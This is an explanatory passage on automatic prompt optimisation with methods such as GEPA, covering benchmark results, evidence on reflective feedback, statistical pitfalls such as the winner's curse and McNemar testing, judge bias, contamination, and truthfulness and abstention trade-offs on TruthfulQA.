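If the search always edited the prompt with the best average, it could lose a useful rule that some weaker prompt contains. GEPA looks at the questions one by one instead. Suppose the pool's validation set had only four questions, and the seed prompt, prompt A (which asks for only the time, price or number) and prompt B (which asks for "not stated" when the leaflet has no answer) scored as follows:

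| Question | Seed | A | B | Best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening time | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Locker price (not in the leaflet) | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Adult ticket price | 1 | 1 | 1 | Seed, A, B |
| Towel hire (not in the leaflet) | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | |

All three prompts are among the best on at least one question. GEPA then removes any prompt that another dominates, meaning the other does at least as well on every question and better on at least one. A dominates the seed because it ties on three questions and does better on the one about the opening time. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both stay and form the Pareto front.

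GEPA draws the next parent from the remaining prompts, with each prompt's chance in proportion to the number of questions on which it has the best or joint-best score. A has two such questions and B has three, so A has a 2/5 chance and B a 3/5 chance. If GEPA draws A and the minibatch includes a question that the leaflet doesn't answer, the optimiser model may well add B's rule to A.

An optional step called Merge combines two lines of descent. If one line has improved the prompt that writes search queries and another has improved the prompt that writes answers, Merge takes the better version of each. It can't combine A and B, because both are versions of the same prompt.

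*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) traces a GEPA search with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The one-line seed prompt scored 0.859 on the validation set. The first edit added instructions to put only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals, which raised the score to 0.868. The second edit built on the first by adding a convention for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about the subject, and it scored 0.919. The next two edits failed on their minibatches. A last edit scored 0.912 and stayed on the Pareto front because it did better on some questions, but the second edit still had the highest overall score. Much of what GEPA added in this run concerned the form of the answer, as with prompt A.

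### What GEPA gained, and where it lost

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. Besides HotpotQA and IFBench, there were HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), PUPA (answering requests without leaking private details), the 2025 AIME and the mathematics part of LiveBench. They compared it with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's weights. The test scores, from the paper's second version, are percentages:

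| Task | Qwen3 8B: seed | GRPO | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
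| LiveBench maths | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

GEPA's average gain was 12.2 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and 9.6 on Qwen3 8B. The gains were uneven, with HotpotQA alone contributing more than two-fifths of the total for GPT-4.1 Mini. The seed prompt for HotpotQA contained no advice. A person who spent an hour thinking about the task would probably have written some of the same instructions, but the study did not compare GEPA's prompts with prompts written that way.

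GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks with less than a third of GRPO's 24,000 rollouts, which is strong evidence that it learns more from each one. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would lose with a larger budget, and Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often train on hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO won on AIME, with 38% against 32%, but the test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the difference is nine correct answers out of 150. Still, training weights plausibly helps more with hard mathematics, where a written rule can't supply a missing skill.

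Optimised prompts sometimes score below the seed prompt. GEPA without Merge never did so in these experiments, but with Merge, Qwen3 8B's IFBench score fell from 36.90% to 28.23%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this drop to the timing of the merges and the share of the budget they used. The IFBench test set also deliberately includes kinds of constraint that are absent from the training data, so advice that suits the training constraints may not help on the test set, and may even lower the score. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27.33% to 20.00%, and TextGrad lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's from 49.33% to 46.67%.

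### Instructions overtake examples

GEPA, which optimises only instructions, beat MIPROv2 on all six tasks with both models, and MIPROv2's prompts were up to 9.2 times as long. In 2024, Wan and colleagues had found that examples mattered more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own output, and partly to GEPA's design.

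The GEPA paper's own figures suggest that examples are still useful. On GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 averaged 58.67% with examples and 57.14% without them. The averages are close, but examples raised the HotpotQA score from 38% to 58% and lowered the PUPA score from about 92% to 83%. GEPA's lead therefore probably comes more from better instructions than from any general weakness of examples. The comparison did not include GEPA's instructions combined with selected examples, which might have done better still.

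### Does the diagnosis have to be right?

If reflection works by finding the real cause of a failure, it should fail when the errors it is given are fake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* GPT-4 wrote prompts for two target models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, on four tasks. In one experiment, the researchers altered Llama 2's answers at random and gave GPT-4 the resulting fake errors to diagnose. On three of the tasks, the prompts improved about as much as they did with real errors. On the fourth, counting objects, they did slightly worse.

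GPT-4's criticisms were also much the same whether the errors were real or fake. In the counting task, a common complaint was that the target model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This complaint made up 12% of the criticisms of fake errors, 20% of those of Llama 2's real errors and 22.7% of those of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4 sometimes repeated it even when the prompt already contained a rule to count them as one. From the second round onwards, more than half of all criticisms repeated an earlier one about the same prompt. Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from what it already knew about such tasks.

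Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Their tasks were expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. They gave the optimiser wrong answers labelled as correct. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task, whereas numerical gradients calculated from wrong labels would push a model towards wrong answers. However, the test could easily have missed moderate harm. With 30 runs per setting, it had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, and the chance was only 12% in the settings that chose prompts on a validation set, which had five runs each.

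Their explanation is that the optimiser mostly learns general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short enough to finish, and that this advice hardly depends on the details of any one question. Even a false diagnosis can help. In one Web of Lies run, the target model answered "unknown" about every character. A critic model then wrongly wrote that all three characters in one puzzle were telling the truth. In response, the optimiser added a rule to the prompt, in capital letters, that the puzzles always have definite answers. The rule is false, since it is sometimes impossible to determine whether a character is telling the truth, but "unknown" is so rarely the right answer that the prompt scored unusually well.

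The optimiser model still seems to gain from seeing the questions and some sign of failure, even when the stated cause is wrong. Melcer and colleagues also asked Claude to improve the prompt without showing it any data. This helped on the science and arithmetic tasks, but feedback did better on arithmetic. In the runs without a validation step, feedback also did better on Web of Lies, and leaving out the correct answers altogether lowered accuracy on that task.

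Ma and colleagues found similar counter-evidence when they let the reflective method edit prompts for one or two rounds and then switched to plain paraphrasing. In most tasks, the resulting prompts beat those from paraphrasing alone, so the early edits must have added something useful. They also usually beat prompts from continued reflection, which suggests that GPT-4's edits often contained good ideas that were badly worded for the target model.

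The target model may also fail to follow a good edit. When Ma and colleagues inserted simple, checkable instructions into the prompts, such as including the word "Alright", GPT-3.5 Turbo followed them less than 30% of the time in most rounds. An optimiser that identified the step where the target model failed, split it into smaller steps and added a worked demonstration of how to follow them was more successful. With it, Llama 2's accuracy at counting objects reached 88.5%, compared with 45.5% for the best prompt from the ProTeGi family. Without the demonstration, the same instructions scored 38.5%.

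Changing which errors the optimiser model reads is another way to test their value. Chen and colleagues' version of GEPA replaces at most one of the three questions in a minibatch with one that targets a known weakness of the parent prompt. On a task that involves tracking a user's requests through a conversation, this finished 1.1 points higher over ten runs than replacing the question at random, so the choice of errors does matter somewhat. Compared with ordinary GEPA, though, the method mostly improved prompts faster, and in a ten-run replication that advantage had disappeared by the end of the budget.

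These findings are weaker evidence against GEPA than they may seem. In the experiments with false information, the optimiser model's main evidence of failure was a wrong answer next to a supposedly correct one. GEPA's feedback on HotpotQA names the missing articles, which no optimiser model could guess from general knowledge. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Melcer and colleagues tested such feedback. But Agrawal and colleagues didn't run GEPA with the feedback removed or scrambled, so their benchmark results can't establish that the feedback is what helps.

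### Better edits or more attempts?

Any method that writes many prompts and keeps the best will tend to improve the prompt, even if its diagnoses of mistakes are worthless. When Ma and colleagues gave every method the same starting prompts and the same number of candidates, paraphrasing did as well on many tasks as the methods that reflect on mistakes. They plotted the best of three runs for each method, so small differences are hard to trust, but a large and general advantage for reflection would probably have been visible.

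Melcer and colleagues tested whether a validation step helps by protecting a good prompt from a harmful edit or by giving the search several chances to find an unusually good one. The program wrote between one and five candidate prompts per round and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt, with 15 runs for each number of candidates. Validating one candidate, which can only protect the current prompt, was not significantly better than accepting every edit, but validating five was clearly better (p = 0.0014). This supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from trying more prompts, although the evidence is from a single set-up on Web of Lies, the task on which one odd rule about "unknown" can raise the score.

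GEPA's ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method and leaves the rest alone, also indicates that the search matters a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing parents, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B:

| Rule for choosing the parent | Average score | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed prompt) | 48.84% | |
| Always the prompt with the best average | 54.89% | 6.05 |
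| Beam of the best four | 53.95% | 5.11 |
| Pareto sampling | 61.28% | 12.44 |

All three searches used the same kinds of feedback and generated edits in the same way, but Pareto sampling doubled the gain. Similarly, on GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad used the same metric as GEPA, nearly the same feedback and a similar budget, but gained an average of 6.1 points, compared with GEPA's 12.2. Reading mistakes alone can't explain GEPA's lead over other methods that also read them.

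Comparing TextGrad with MIPROv2 gives a rough estimate of how much a model gains from reading its mistakes. MIPROv2, when run without examples, writes its instructions without diagnosing errors. It gained 4.1 points on the same six tasks, two points fewer than TextGrad, but the methods differ in many other ways that may explain the gap. A cleaner experiment would keep GEPA's acceptance test, Pareto sampling and budget the same, and give the optimiser model either the real feedback or feedback from unrelated questions. If the gain persisted with the unrelated feedback, most of it would come from the search.

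### The same edit on different tasks

A diagnosis can also be right about the failure and still lead to an edit that doesn't suit the task. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser. For each kind of edit and each group of tasks, they calculated

Δ = Σ wᵢTᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢTᵢ − Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)

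where Yᵢ is the change in accuracy after edit i, and Tᵢ is 1 if the edit had the feature in question and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is larger for edits that were unlikely given the earlier prompt, which makes the two groups more alike in their starting points. Four associations survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

| What the edit added | Tasks | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
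| Directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential tasks | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential tasks | +6.2 points |

The sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words, require the model to carry out steps in order. The mathematics result comes mostly from one easy data set, and the models already averaged 97% on the mathematics tasks, so an edit could lower their score far more than it could raise it.

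Gong and Wen also report that some edits help on one kind of task and hurt on another, but most of these reversals did not hold after the correction. For instance, redundant material was associated with a 3.2-point improvement on commonsense questions but with worse scores on sequential tasks. When they checked this feature using word count as a rough proxy for redundancy, longer prompts were associated with better scores on sequential tasks, which contradicts the original result.

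The study is observational, so it can't establish that the edits caused the changes. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because a prompt is already doing badly, and a single edit often changes several things at once. The main data also come from an optimiser guided by scores. For reflective methods, Gong and Wen ran only a simpler check of the direction of the effects, using another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA. In those pairs, longer prompts were associated with a 1.7-point improvement on sequential tasks and a 1.4-point decline on questions that need several facts. Differences that small would be very hard to detect on a minibatch of three questions.

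## How can one tell whether a measured gain is real?

A gain is probably real if the optimised prompt clearly beats the seed prompt on questions not used in the search. The winning prompt's validation score is weaker evidence because it includes some luck.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a search produces 20 candidate prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 100 validation questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best candidate's expected score is

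p + κ · √( p(1 − p) / n ) = 70% + 1.87 × 4.6 points ≈ 78.6%

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of questions, and κ is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If the seed prompt also has a true accuracy of 70%, the search will report a gain of about 8.6 points that doesn't exist. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also affects people who try several prompts by hand and keep the best, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out.

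The bias is smaller when some candidates really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that amounts to

expected overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

where e is the standard error and s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. With e at 4.6 points, the overstatement is 8.6 points when s is zero but only 3.6 when s is 10 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same pattern in randomised experiments, where the bias is largest with small samples and near-ties.

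Testing all candidates on the same questions also reduces this inflation. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which gives no candidate an advantage. Only the error that differs between candidates inflates the best score relative to the others. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the 8.6 points are multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.75 the best candidate's expected score is about 74.3%.

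Picking the best of many prompts inflates its score less when the prompts' errors are alike, and the reduction can be large. Battle and Gollapudi tried 60 system messages on the same 100 mathematics questions, with Mistral 7B reasoning step by step. The average score was 40.3% and the best was 44%. If the errors had been independent, they alone would have put the best about 11 points above the average. But those messages differed by only a few phrases, so their errors were probably more alike than those of prompts from a real search. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the bias in a program that searches over machine-learning models and found that it reached 0.27 points, about a fifth of an upper bound that assumes independent errors.

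An untouched test set removes the bias because the winner's luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to new ones. In the example, the expected test score is 70% whichever candidate won. The score still has a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 questions, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The test score is unbiased only if the developer doesn't use the test set to choose a prompt, since testing five prompts and reporting the best would bring the same bias back.

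### How large the inflation is in practice

In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang had Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. They compared each final prompt's score on the questions used to choose between prompts with its accuracy on 600 separate questions. The score was 13 to 20 points too high when 16 questions were used to choose, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

They also ran GEPA with Qwen3.5 4B as the target model and 16 validation questions:

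| Task | Gain on validation | Gain on 600 separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most three points. The smaller validation set made GEPA's reported gain misleading, but its real gain was about the same with either set, probably because the smaller one left more of the budget for search. MIPROv2, however, gained 11.4 points on TREC with the larger set and 5.8 with the smaller. These results don't cast doubt on the gains that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, which were measured on separate test sets.

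Mitra and Mahmud (*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, 2026) found a smaller gap. They used GPT-5 to revise prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. The 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test. Of the 12 runs that improved on validation, three fell on test, but each answered only one fewer question correctly overall, which could easily be chance.

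The winner's curse can't explain the whole gap. In eight of the 17 runs, the program returned the last prompt instead of the one with the best validation score, yet these runs still gained an average of 7.8 points on validation and only 3.4 on test. The optimiser model had read the validation questions whose outcomes changed, so it could tailor the prompt to them.

In other cases almost all of the gain disappears on the test set. *SPLICE* (2026) reports an experiment on rating the sentiment of film reviews in which the score rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation set but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test set. A small development set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development questions, but their scores on 120 separate questions differed by more than eight points.

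### Questions gained and questions lost

Since an optimised prompt usually corrects some answers and spoils others, Mitra and Mahmud count recoveries (wrong before, right after) and regressions (right before, wrong after). In one run, GPT-4.1 Mini had to decide whether statements were hearsay under US evidence law. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the 49 test questions, the results were:

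| | Right with new prompt | Wrong with new prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with seed prompt | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Wrong with seed prompt | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 36 | 13 | 49 |

The net gain was one question, but 13 answers changed. In five of the nine combinations of benchmark and target model, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net difference. Some answers would have changed even without a prompt edit, since models don't always repeat their answers. When Mitra and Mahmud re-ran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following questions, one outcome changed, compared with ten when they used an edited prompt. Counting regressions is also useful when the model is updated and the prompt stays the same.

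McNemar's test uses only the questions whose outcomes changed. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a recovery as a regression, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Seven against six is as even as 13 can be, so p = 1 and the table gives no evidence of a gain. On the instruction-following questions, the same target model had 12 recoveries and two regressions, so

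p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The terms in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two regressions among 14 changes, and the factor of 2 accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. The two runs changed almost the same number of answers, but only the second is good evidence of an improvement.

In the swimming-pool example, the number of correct answers rose from 23 to 31 out of 40, a gain of 20 points. If nine answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong, p is about 0.02. If 14 went from wrong to right and six went from right to wrong, the gain is the same but p is about 0.12.

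A report should also give the uncertainty of the gain. The standard error of a paired gain is

√( (q − Δ²) / n )

where q is the share of answers that changed between right and wrong, and Δ is the gain. For the hearsay run this is 7.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +16 points. If a fifth of the answers change and the true gain is five points, it takes about 320 test questions for the gain to be twice its standard error.

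The winner's curse also affects p-values when many prompts are tested. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* ran eight McNemar tests, each comparing the best and second-best methods on 200 questions. The smallest p-value was 0.219, for a lead of two points. No difference was significant after Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight and caps the result at 1.

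### What generalisation bounds add

A generalisation bound limits how far a prompt's true error rate can exceed its error rate on a sample, even when the search chose the prompt using that sample. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, work with bounds of a type called PAC-Bayes. For one chosen prompt, a standard version is roughly that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

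true error ≤ sample error + √( ( −log P(prompt) + log(n/δ) ) / 2n )

where n is the number of questions and P(prompt) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text. The developer must fix this language model and its instructions without using the n questions. The penalty is small for a short, ordinary prompt. It is large for a long or odd one, because there are so many such prompts that one of them could easily fit the sample by accident.

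Madras and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech. They searched for prompts with a low error bound, calculated with a variant of this formula at 90% confidence. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A 30-word prompt that they had optimised for accuracy had a test error of 14.1%, but its bound was above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so the experiment can't show that favouring natural prompts improves accuracy.

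Getting a bound below 100% from 150 to 300 examples was progress, because earlier work of this kind had used thousands. The bounds also help explain why searching over natural-sounding text overfits less than the huge number of possible prompts would suggest.

These bounds, however, are of little practical use when the prompt is long and data are scarce. The 30-word prompt had a −log P of about 83. At the same rate per word, a 500-word prompt would need about 70,000 questions to bring the penalty down to ten points. If the prompt is fixed before testing, about 115 questions not used to develop it give the same ten-point margin at the same confidence (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages). A developer with few questions should therefore keep some for testing. Hu and Tang found that even 64 separate questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical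 error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

### One search run or several

Even when a test set shows that one prompt beats another, it doesn't show that the optimiser would do as well if it were run again. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define an optimiser's performance as the expected score on new questions of the prompt that a complete search returns. This expected score averages over both the choice of development questions and the random choices made during the search, so estimating it requires several complete runs.

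In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA three times on a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. The gains on 500 test tasks were 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reporting only the best run would have overstated the average gain by about a fifth.

Other searches vary much more. In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) repeated one structured search on a financial task, changing only its random choices. Some runs ended near 0.57 and others near 0.13, while the unoptimised prompt scored 0.67. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers 141 searches on eight models, reports that MIPROv2 scored below the baseline more often than not.

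The model's answers also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. Yang and Li set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but repeated scores still varied by about 0.007 within a day and drifted by 0.028 between days. A developer should therefore run both prompts on the same day. Checking the model name returned with each answer also helps, because a service Yang and Li used sent some requests to a different model during outages without notice.

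### Weak seed prompts and biased judges

A gain can be real but be weak evidence of the optimiser's quality if the seed prompt was bare, as GEPA's was for HotpotQA. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen3.5 4B started from a one-sentence instruction and gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all of it from the first rewrite. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompt, with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Optimisation can also make a good prompt much worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports that a seed prompt scored 62.4%, while GEPA versions tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%.

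A fair comparison includes a prompt that a competent person has spent some time on. Lumer and colleagues came close to this when they tested the general rules from GEPA's winning prompt on their own. On 100 test tasks, these rules gained 0.047, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. GEPA's search found the rules, so this doesn't show that a person would have found them, and with only 100 tasks the 0.047 gain could be due to chance.

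A judge model that accepts both prompts' wrong answers at the same rate only makes the measured gain slightly smaller. A judge that treats the two sets of answers differently can show a gain where there is none. Suppose both prompts are 70% accurate, but the new one produces longer answers, and the judge accepts 15% of its wrong answers instead of 5%. The measured gain is then 0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points, although accuracy hasn't improved. An untouched test set can't remove this error, because the same judge grades it. The search may even learn the judge's rubric and write it into the prompt.

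People can check a gain by grading a sample of answers from both prompts without knowing which prompt produced each answer. Lumer and colleagues had one author label 48 citations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The author and the judge agreed on 80% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and most of the judge's errors were lenient. They also repeated the comparison on 12 tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, in case OpenAI's models favoured their own family. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. This result is reassuring, though 12 tasks are very few.

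### Copied questions and extra computation

If the optimiser model has access to the test questions, it can write their answers into the prompt. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave it access on the hearsay task, accuracy on 64 test questions reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without access. For their main results, they searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the data. This check, which can't detect paraphrases, found only a generic mathematical phrase and a true-or-false answer template.

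Similar questions in the training and test sets can cause the same problem, so Lumer and colleagues made sure that the sets shared no topics. Nearly half of their winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. Surprisingly, this hardly helped on those questions, where the prompt gained 0.090, about the same as its 0.079 on the test set. The validation gain was 0.202, and they attribute the excess to selecting the prompt on 24 tasks with a noisy judge.

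Optimised prompts also tend to use more computation. Theirs raised the agent's token use by about 32%, and almost all of the increase was in input tokens. Zhang and Zhao show how much unequal computation can distort a comparison. Zhang and Zhao's program beat two competitors on 59.4% of datasets when it chose models on the test set and ran for about twice its time limit. When both faults were corrected, it won on 34.3%, and most of the drop came from equalising the computation.

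A fair check gives the seed prompt as many tokens as the optimised prompt, for example by taking a majority vote over several of its answers. The output limit matters too, since a low one can cut off answers to a prompt that asks for reasoning. Han and Kim (2026) found this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* when they raised their limit from 200 to 1,024 tokens.

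### What a report of a gain should state

*SPLICE* lists details that studies easily leave out, such as the seed prompt, model versions and the rules for extracting answers. Hu and Tang ask for a separate test score with its standard error, and Mitra and Mahmud for the numbers of recoveries and regressions. Together with the checks above, a reasonable minimum is:

- the full text of both prompts, and how much work went into the seed prompt
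- the snapshots of the target, optimiser and judge models, with the temperature, output limit and scoring rules
- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, how the developers separated them, and how often they used the test set
- the number of candidates, rollouts and complete search runs, with the result of every run
- the validation gain, and the test gain with its 95% interval
- the recoveries and regressions on the test set, with a paired test
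- the judge's agreement with people, measured separately for each prompt
- the average tokens and cost per answer with each prompt

If the swimming-pool assistant had nine recoveries and one regression, the main result would be reported as "23 to 31 correct out of 40; gain 20 points, 95% interval 6 to 34; p = 0.02; one search run."

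## Does prompt optimisation make answers more truthful?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, across 38 subjects including health, law and politics. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because the model has learned them from text that people wrote. A model that imitates text better may therefore give more of them, and in 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful.

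Each answer gets two scores, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. "No comment" and "I don't know" count as truthful, even when the model could have given the right answer. An answer is informative if it reduces the uncertainty that the question raises.

A person with internet access answered 94% of the questions they tried truthfully, and 87% both truthfully and informatively. GPT-3's figures were 58% and 21% with the best of several hand-written prompts. The choice of prompt greatly affected how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but not how often they were both truthful and informative, so the better prompts had mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

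### APE's search for truthful prompts

Zhou and colleagues applied APE, their method of proposing many instructions and keeping the best, to TruthfulQA in 2022. They drew 100 questions at random for the search and kept the other 717 for testing. They used InstructGPT to generate 200 candidate prompts, then scored each prompt on truthfulness, informativeness and the share of answers that were both, using two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned as graders. For each metric, they took the ten prompts that did best on the 100 search questions and reported their average, which makes the result less dependent on one lucky prompt.

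With APE's prompts, over 40% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 30% for Lin and colleagues' "helpful" prompt. The prompts chosen on the 100 training questions also did well on the 717 test questions, so the gain was probably real. The baseline was weak, though, and Zhou and colleagues did not find the gain surprising, because nobody had chosen the human prompt very carefully.

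Some of the winning prompts reached very high truthfulness by making the model say "No comment". One told the model to either answer each question or decline by saying it had no comment. Most of the best prompts were strong on one score and weak on the other, as one would expect when the search can easily change how often the model gives a definite answer.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their TruthfulQA results are not comparable with the benchmark's published scores. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark for zero-shot use, with no example questions in the prompt, and did not tune their own prompts on its questions. APE's prompts also contained no examples, but APE selected those prompts using 100 of the benchmark's questions.

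### How far to trust the benchmark now

TruthfulQA is still the standard test of its kind, according to Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) in *Judging by the Cover*, but its multiple-choice versions have serious faults. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, for example by looking for the odd one out among the options. The benchmark's creators responded with a version with two options per question, which they recommend in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post from January 2025. They also note that the most capable models now often score highest, the reverse of the 2021 finding.

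The new version has its own shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations and hedges. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without the question, mostly from the number of negations. The questions are about misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of 12 benchmarks, also found 47% of TruthfulQA online.

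A prompt search could easily exploit the negation shortcut. The short instruction "Prefer the option that denies something" would probably raise a weak model's score, even on held-out questions, because they come from the same benchmark. Testing on held-out questions helps rule out lucky gains, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that the training and test questions share. APE's experiment avoids this particular problem because the model wrote its answers in full.

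### When guessing pays

Whether a search favours cautious prompts depends on how heavily its scoring penalises wrong answers. Suppose a developer tests two prompts on 100 questions. Prompt A gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while prompt B gives 65 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 25 abstentions.

| Metric | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers) | 70 | 65 | A |
| Truthfulness (answers that aren't wrong) | 70 | 90 | B |
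| Right − 0.1 × wrong | 67 | 64 | A |
| Right − 0.25 × wrong | 62.5 | 62.5 | Tie |
| Right − 1 × wrong | 40 | 55 | B |

The last three rows use the metric "right minus k times wrong". The prompts tie at k = 0.25, where 70 − 30k = 65 − 10k. Switching from A to B loses 5 right answers and avoids 20 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

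The same metric implies a rule for single questions. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k(1 − p) on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better only when

p > k / (1 + k)

The model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 20% for k = 0.25, 50% for k = 1, and 80% for k = 4. A swimming pool's operator might choose a low k for questions about towel prices and a high k for questions about chlorine allergies.

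Plain accuracy corresponds to k = 0, where any guess is worth making. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4.1 mini had to write code from incomplete instructions. GEPA's prompt told the model to infer the most likely intended behaviour from the conventions of coding challenges. This failed when the tests needed an argument missing from the instructions. A different system prompt, with guidelines optimised to help the model notice missing information, made it abstain more appropriately.

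Some developers already penalise some errors more than others. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) gives GEPA such a metric to optimise prompts for a model that screens studies for a research review. It recommends reporting final results with ordinary measures on held-out records, because the metric is only meant to guide the search.

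Abstention also leaves some questions unanswered, a drawback that a truthfulness score does not show. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested hand-written abstention prompts on the multiple-choice TruthfulQA with 11 models, including GPT-5.5. The model lists the facts it needs, rates its confidence in each, and answers only if the average is at least 0.90. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this reduced wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. The models still answered 87.6% of the questions, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 86.9% to 89.7%.

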